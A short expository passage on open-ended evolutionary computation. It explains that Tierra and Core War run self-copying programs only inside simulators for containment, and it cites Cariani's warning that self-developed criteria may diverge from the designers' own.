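The designer also loses control over what appears. A search for mathematical constructions can be very open because an unchecked construction does no harm, but a self-copying program might do harm before anyone checks it. Ray ran Tierra on a simulated computer partly because programs evolving in real machine code might become viruses that would be hard to eradicate. Core War warriors also run only inside a simulator. In both cases, the researchers controlled where the programs could run instead of what they would do.

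That is enough for studying evolution, but not for getting a particular job done. Ray quotes the theorist Peter Cariani's warning that devices which develop their own criteria would not be useful for our purposes, because those criteria might diverge from ours. An open-ended search can still supply candidates for a job, as long as its users decide in advance which tests a candidate must pass before it leaves the simulator.
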